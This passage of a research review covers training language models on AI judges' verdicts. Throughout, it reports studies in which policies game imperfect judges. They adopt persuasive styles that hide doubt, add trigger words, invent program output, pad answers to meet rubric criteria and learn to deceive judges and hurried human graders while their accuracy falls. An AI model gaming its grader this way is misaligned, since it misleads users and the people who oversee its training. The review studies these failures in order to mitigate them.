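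Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that, in the general case, accuracy depends on the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers passed against the share of wrong answers passed at every cut-off. With unlimited attempts, accuracy depends only on the strictest end of the curve. They also show that good results with few attempts generally don't predict the results with many, because a judge can be useful at ordinary cut-offs and still give its highest scores to some wrong answers.

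*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on the model's coverage, meaning how well its attempts cover the good answers. If the model never produces a right answer, a stricter judge can't select one.

### When errors only slow training down

Repeated attempts leave the policy as it was, but training changes which answers it writes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a judge's mistakes only slow the learning or can reverse it. They studied a common training algorithm, GRPO, which has the policy answer each question several times and reinforces the answers with above-average rewards. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers *w* changes over time as

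$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *J* is Youden's index, which is one minus the sum of the false alarm rate and the false approval rate.

If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace the right ones. Training with a judge whose *J* is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge, but it reaches the same result. The equation also shows why hard tasks are slow to learn. With the judge from the table, a policy that is right 5% of the time improves about 27 times more slowly than one that is right half the time, and a policy that is never right doesn't improve at all.

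Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly flipping the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Other evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

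In all these experiments, the wrong verdicts were random, so the policy couldn't learn to produce the kinds of errors that get approved. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) quotes Rad and colleagues' own warning that real checkers have "persistent biases".

### When errors depend on style

Suppose a policy can answer in an honest style that admits doubt or in a persuasive style that hides it. The judge passes 96% of right answers in either style, but the persuasive errors are harder for it to spot:

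| | Honest style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Errors that pass | 40% | 90% |
| Answers that are right and pass | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Answers that are wrong and pass | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| Average reward | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Training therefore favours the persuasive style, although it is less accurate. If the judge approved 40% of errors in both styles, the persuasive style would score only 0.74 and training would favour the honest one. Training favours the persuasive style once the judge approves more than 54% of that style's errors.

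An overall error rate measured before training wouldn't reveal the problem. If the policy starts out using the persuasive style 5% of the time, the judge's overall false approval rate is 43% and *J* is a respectable 0.53. Once the policy uses only the persuasive style, its average reward has risen from 0.80 to 0.94, but its accuracy has fallen from 69.5% to 60%. *J* has dropped to 0.06 but has never been negative, so someone looking only at its sign would have predicted steady improvement.

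This example leaves out the possibility that the policy also becomes more accurate within the persuasive style. The incentive for that would be small, because a right answer in that style earns 0.06 more on average than a wrong one (0.96 versus 0.90). In the honest style the difference is 0.56.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced similar effects on purpose. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they added one error at a time. With no errors added, the models went from about 20% right to about 90%. Moderate random errors only delayed this improvement.

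Errors that a model could learn to trigger did more damage. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin that way and its accuracy stalled at a lower level. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output. "Certainly" did less damage because answers beginning with it usually still contained proper working, which the "python" answers lacked.

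Wrong rejections were less harmful. In one run the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to do its calculations in Chinese. The initial error rate was also a poor guide to how training would go. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors on one side only, the range of wrong answers it passed was halved, but training went worse because the rewards now pushed the model in one direction.

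These were simple sums with artificial errors, so they show what can happen but not how often AI judges cause it. Training runs with real judges are better evidence on that.

### Correcting the rewards

The earlier formula has a counterpart for training. Instead of giving one point for a pass and none for a fail, a developer can give

$$\frac{r - f}{J}$$

where *r* is the original reward of 1 or 0 and *f* is the false approval rate. For the judge in the first example, a pass is then worth 1.19 points and a fail −3.57. Right answers earn one point on average and wrong answers earn zero, as they would with a perfect judge.

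In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections based on a checker's error rates, and both improved training with artificial and with real errors. But with one overall error rate, the formula above shifts and stretches all rewards in the same way, so the persuasive style still gets a higher reward than the honest one. Separate error rates for each style would solve this, but the developer would first have to know which styles to look for.

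*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can tell from the judge's verdicts alone whether the answers it approves are right. The judge could give exactly the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every approved answer is right and one where some are wrong. The policy would receive the same rewards in both worlds and so learn the same things, and the training records would be identical. No monitor that uses only those records can tell the worlds apart, and no adjustment based on them is guaranteed to reduce the approved errors without also reducing right answers.

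They also derive the exact condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. If *p* is the share of answers that the judge approves and *q* is the share of approved answers that are wrong, it happens when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from approved answers becoming less accurate, and the right side is the gain from more answers being approved. The judge's verdicts reveal *p* but not *q*. (The proof assumes that the judge never rejects a right answer and that its verdicts on given answers don't change during training.)

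The impossibility result holds only if the developer knows nothing else about which answers are right, and developers usually know something. An empty answer is wrong whatever the judge's verdict, and if the judge approves two contradictory answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. Developers can find some errors this way, but it won't help much when the mistakes are plausible and consistent with each other.

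Moya and colleagues propose having someone check whether a sample of approved answers is correct and adjusting the training accordingly. In their experiments with a language model, this reduced approved errors and increased correctness. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker on every tenth training step mostly fixed the stalled runs, but the collapsing run needed it on every second step.

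In the example with two styles, about 15% of the approved honest answers are wrong, compared with 38% of the approved persuasive ones. A fairly small audit, checking 100 of each, would almost certainly show the difference. The auditor would have to know the right answers, though, or they might be persuaded too.

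## Training a model on an AI judge's verdicts

The first models trained on AI verdicts performed well. Bai and colleagues tested the 52-billion-parameter chatbot from *Constitutional AI* (2022) by paying raters to talk to it and to other models and choose between their replies. The raters found it less harmful than a similarly helpful chatbot trained on human labels.

A year later, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a large version as the judge. They also trained the small model on human feedback, and human raters assessed both results:

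| Measure | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that raters preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies that raters preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies that raters found harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

These tasks were probably easy for the judge. It had the original text when it compared summaries, and harm is mostly visible in the reply itself. The raters mostly reported which answer they liked and didn't check facts. The results therefore show that AI feedback could replace human feedback on tasks where an ordinary reader can assess the answer.

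Training on a judge's verdicts can also raise accuracy on problems with a right answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics for 100 steps, using rewards from a judge that reports its confidence. On the MATH500 test set, the policy then solved 31 problems that it had failed in all four attempts before training, and lost 15 that it used to solve. This net gain of 16 problems is close to the 20 from using an answer key as the reward (32 gained, 12 lost) and well above the 3 from random rewards (25 gained, 22 lost). But before training, the policy could already solve 85% of the test problems within four attempts, so most of them were probably easy for the judge too.

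### Rewards from written criteria

For open-ended questions, developers often base the reward on how many of a rubric's criteria the judge finds that an answer meets.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Stronger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

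The GPQA result is more trustworthy than the HealthBench result because GPQA questions have an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have partly learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
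|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without the reference helped about as much as showing the judge the reference. Rubrics written from the reference did best, so some of the gain comes from the correct information supplied. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes another way to supply such information, in which researchers used answer keys for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either reward alone.

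Several of the same researchers at Scale AI later looked for weaknesses in the method. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers on the same rubrics but did not affect the training. The panel can also be wrong, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

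With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members thought the policy's answers didn't meet. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

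Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not the required dose. The judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, and answers that were merely on the right topic.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. After medical training with gpt-oss-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual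 correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

So a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward false statements if hardly any of the criteria concern whether the statements are true. HealthBench's rubrics have a similar emphasis, with 76% of their weight on content that should be present. Some of the gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured on HealthBench may therefore reflect better coverage more than better accuracy.

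### Approval rises and accuracy falls

Mathematics problems with known answers give a cleaner test, because researchers can hide the answers during training and check the model's work against them afterwards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using problems like those in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The model they trained was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

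The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems, and the policy started slightly below that. Training on the judge's verdicts alone raised the policy's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with the true answers. The judge-trained policy's accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling that policy's right answers from its wrong ones.

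This result supports both sides of the argument about weak judges. The policy outscored its judge by about six points, which fits the idea that checking is easier than solving. But a developer without the true answers wouldn't have known when performance peaked and could easily have trained past that point.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same policy and rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With debate, peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and held up for many more steps. Some of that stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate. The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

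Giving the judge a few true answers may prevent accuracy from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers gave the judge the true answers to 10% of the training problems, or even to 1%.

### Which judges fail, and how badly

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. He paired them with eight judges, none of which saw a reference answer. These are the changes over 150 steps for some of the pairs, measured on 200 problems that weren't used in training:

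| Policy | Judge | Answers that the judge approved | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |

None of the 12 pairs improved by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, it gained 5.4 points on a larger test. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the same change, which is within the margin of error, so the judges don't fully explain why it failed to improve, though they do seem to have caused its losses.

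Before training, every judge was clearly better than chance. At Wang's cut-off, they passed 80% of right answers and between 16% and 56% of wrong ones. Youden's *J* was therefore positive for all of them, and the simple theory of Rad and colleagues would predict slow but steady improvement. But the theory assumes that the false approval rate stays the same, and here it rose during training to around 50% for Qwen2.5-7B and to between 76% and 99% for the other judges.

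The errors the judge approved were ordinary. Qwen2.5-7B approved a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. GPT-4 had approved almost the same kind of mistake in the shopping sum that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023.

Wang wanted to know whether the damage depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy or on how good the judge is. The 3B judge was about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of the 1.5B policy. If the damage depended on the size ratio, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled as the 7B judge, but it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Better judges were also less deeply fooled overall. Twelve pairs are too few to fully separate the two explanations, and only one of the judges was smaller than its policy,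 so the experiment hardly covers policies stronger than their judges.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems without reasoning first, judge its own answers, and train on pairs of approved and rejected ones. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval wasn't inflated.

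Judges that played no part in the training also approved a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after it. Gemma-3-12B's false approval rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 57% to 77%. Even when three judges from different companies all had to approve an answer, the rate rose from 44% to 55%.

Inflation was much smaller when the policy was usually right. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap between approval and accuracy was only 8.6 points. The model scored 89% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and showed no inflation there. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge can't overrate a policy by more than its share of wrong answers.

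Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's cut its false approval rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, and training on these verdicts kept the rate near zero. A judge that answers independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong. This limit is much weaker on hard tasks, because a judge that solves only 40% of the problems could still approve up to 60% of the wrong answers.

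### When the measure can be fooled as well

When a task has no right answers, researchers have to use another model as the standard for grading. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and two other small policies to follow general instructions. The judges were Qwen3 models trained to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, which also graded the finished policies.

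Policies trained with judges that gave a score straight away got ever higher scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120B began to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why this divergence is informative even though neither model is always right. If one judge were more generous by a fixed amount, its scores would be higher throughout, but the two sets of scores wouldn't move in opposite directions.

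The judges that reasoned before marking seemed much better, because the policies trained with them also got high marks from gpt-oss-120B. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to win approval through deception. Such answers also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public test. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in that test's creative-writing section and ranked above several far stronger models.

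The scores alone would not have shown this. The usual check on a judge wouldn't have helped much either, since the two kinds of judge agreed about equally well with gpt-oss-120B before any policy trained on them. An answer key is harder to game than a judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a training method meant to make a model more truthful raised the model's reward and slightly improved its accuracy on short factual questions, from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its TruthfulQA results dropped sharply with either of two judges grading.

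People are vulnerable to the same process. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people with limited time graded a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. After training, the graders approved more answers, though the model wasn't right more often. Their false approval rate rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The problem thus seems to come from rewarding a model for winning the approval of any grader who can't fully check its work, and replacing the AI judge with hurried people wouldn't remove it.

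### What a policy takes over from its judge

A false approval doesn't always spread to other questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on short factual questions in a total of 814 runs. A policy earned one point if the judge accepted its answer, half a point for saying "I don't know", and nothing if the judge rejected its answer.

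When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question only. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on their verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. One likely reason the arithmetic runs differed is that a convincing way of presenting a solution works for many problems, while a false name or date is useless for any other question. Yue and Vance found that stylistic habits, such as writing longer answers, did carry over to new questions.

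False rejections did more harm. At its normal setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many answers that the policy never learned to admit ignorance, so the researchers also tried stricter settings. These are results for Llama, with scores out of 100 recalculated from the true answers:

| Source of the reward | Score on new questions | Former-state capitals it knew but stopped giving |
|---|---|---|
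| (Before training) | 80.7 | |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, normal setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| The policy's own most common answer before training | 82.9 | 11% |

The right-hand column concerns the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama correctly answered only 12 training questions about such capitals, and the judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers. After training on these verdicts, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known. When the researchers changed a milder judge's verdicts on only those 12 answers, from all accepted to all rejected, refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

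The strictly trained Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Rejections of correct answers were the less harmful kind of error in Egashira and colleagues' artificial sums, but here they made a policy stop answering a whole category of questions. The policy's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal this loss, because it refused less often elsewhere than other equally cautious policies did. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because all five rejected the same answers.

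Policies learned surprisingly few facts from more knowledgeable graders. Training with a grader that had the correct answers corrected about one more answer per hundred new questions than rewarding a policy for repeating its own most common answer. Training mostly improved the policy's ability to detect its own uncertainty. This is good news for developers with weak judges, at least for short factual questions whose answers a model has either learned or hasn't.

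The policy's own majority answer isn't always a safe reward, though. In this experiment, the majority answers came from the model before training and stayed fixed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), they came from the policy as it changed, and it eventually learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Its reward jumped while its accuracy on new problems collapsed.

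### Rewarding only the final answer

An alternative is to drop the judge where possible and reward only final answers that match an answer key. Many of the strongest mathematical models of 2025 were trained this way. Persuasive writing can't get a wrong final answer accepted under this method, but the working isn't checked.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to 146 competition problems. Both models had been trained on final answers. They got 117 answers right, or 80.1%, but only 58 of the solutions had sound reasoning throughout. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none supported by a sound argument. The models often guessed a pattern from a few examples without proving that it held in general.

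A final-answer check passed 59 of the 88 solutions with unsound reasoning, a false approval rate of 67%. GPT-5 passed only about 6% of the flawed olympiad solutions in Pandit and colleagues' test. The two tests used different problems, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but even a perfect check of the final answer evidently misses much unsound reasoning.

Guo and colleagues didn't train any models, so their study can't show how much of the bad reasoning comes from the reward. An older paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), gives better evidence because it compared rewards for final answers with rewards for correct steps. Both gave about the same number of wrong answers, but to get sound steps, the researchers needed either feedback on each step or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system had faulty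 reasoning behind 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs. The reasoning may be unimportant if they need a number that somebody can confirm. But a proof consists of its reasoning, so a developer who wants better proofs needs a way to grade them.

### Training a judge and a prover together

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to build such a grader and keep improving it. Their complaint was that models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious flaws. The procedure, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works like this:

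1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematical experts marked a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. They trained a judge to list a proof's flaws and then mark it, without a reference solution. The closer its mark was to the expert's, the higher its reward.
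3. A judge could still earn full reward by giving the right mark and inventing flaws to justify it. Experts therefore also marked a set of the judge's reports, and the researchers used these marks to train a second judge, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the mark. Its verdict became part of the first judge's reward.
4. They trained a prover with the first judge's mark as the reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how accurate and well justified that assessment was.
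5. The improved prover wrote proofs that were harder to judge. The first judge produced many reports on each one, and the second judge checked them. A proof got a low mark if enough confirmed reports agreed on it, and full marks if no report found a flaw that the second judge confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and the new marks became training data for the next judge.

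The second judge raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by that same judge, and the marks were no less accurate. Automatic marking replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues say it agreed well with expert opinion when they checked.

The final proofs were good by the standards of 2025. Human experts, not the AI judges, graded the best ones. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It got these results through extensive search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof.

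Repeated reading explains how a judge might keep up with a better prover. If one report finds a certain flaw with probability *p*, and *n* reports are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A flaw that the judge notices only 5% of the time would have about a 96% chance of appearing in at least one of 64 reports. The second judge can filter out most of the false alarms because it only has to confirm flaws, not find them. Training on the confirmed flaws then teaches the next judge to find in one reading the kinds of flaws that previously took many.

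But if *p* is zero, it stays zero however many reports the judge writes, so the procedure would give the flawed proof full marks and train the next judge to approve similar proofs. The prover also starts each round as a copy of the judge, so the two are likely to share misconceptions. Fully automatic marking can't correct these misconceptions, though expert marking in the early rounds could. DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a judge can keep improving for a few rounds on competition problems, whose style and methods the experts had already covered, but weaker evidence that it can do so on research mathematics.

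Later work has focused on training better judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a second judge, which rewards the first according to how well its analysis agrees with experts. The first judge passes a proof only if eight separate readings all approve it, and it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest effort on proofs held back from training. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses the proof checker Lean to train its judge, though the judge grades proofs written in ordinary language. Training with Lean could fix the weak point of DeepSeek's loop, because Lean isn't subject to the judge's misconceptions, but it helps only with mathematics that somebody can translate into code.

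### Whether judges can keep pace

Optimists expect judges to improve along with the models they grade, since both are language models. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for AI developers to use each generation of a model to judge the next, and their policy did become better than its judge before the reward became misleading. Wang's results suggest that a judge's own quality matters more than how much better it is than the policy. If so, each generation of judges should be harder to fool, even by policies that have improved just as much.

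There is also evidence against this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden weaknesses in code. Debate worked best for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the supervised model, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. A judge that improves as fast as its policy still has to grade harder work, and Jiang and colleagues' judges had more trouble with programs written by stronger models.

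Others expect AI to progress unevenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main example is research, where AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with checkable results, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote on open questions in AI.

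Unreliable judges are a plausible reason for AI's lag in open-ended work, though Kapoor and colleagues, who write about what AI can do, don't blame them. A policy can train for a very long time against an answer key, a good set of tests or a proof checker, but more training against a judge can eventually make it worse, as in DeepMind's experiment. Open-ended work may also lag for other reasons, such as the months it can take to learn whether an idea is good.

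Open-ended tasks can also become checkable. Proofs used to need an expert reader, but Lean can now check many of them. Similarly, rubrics make medical advice easier to check when the criteria come from people who know the answer. If developers can keep converting tasks this way, the gap between the two kinds of task may close without judges getting much better at assessing work beyond their own ability. This will be hardest for work like an original research plan, where nobody can write the criteria in advance.
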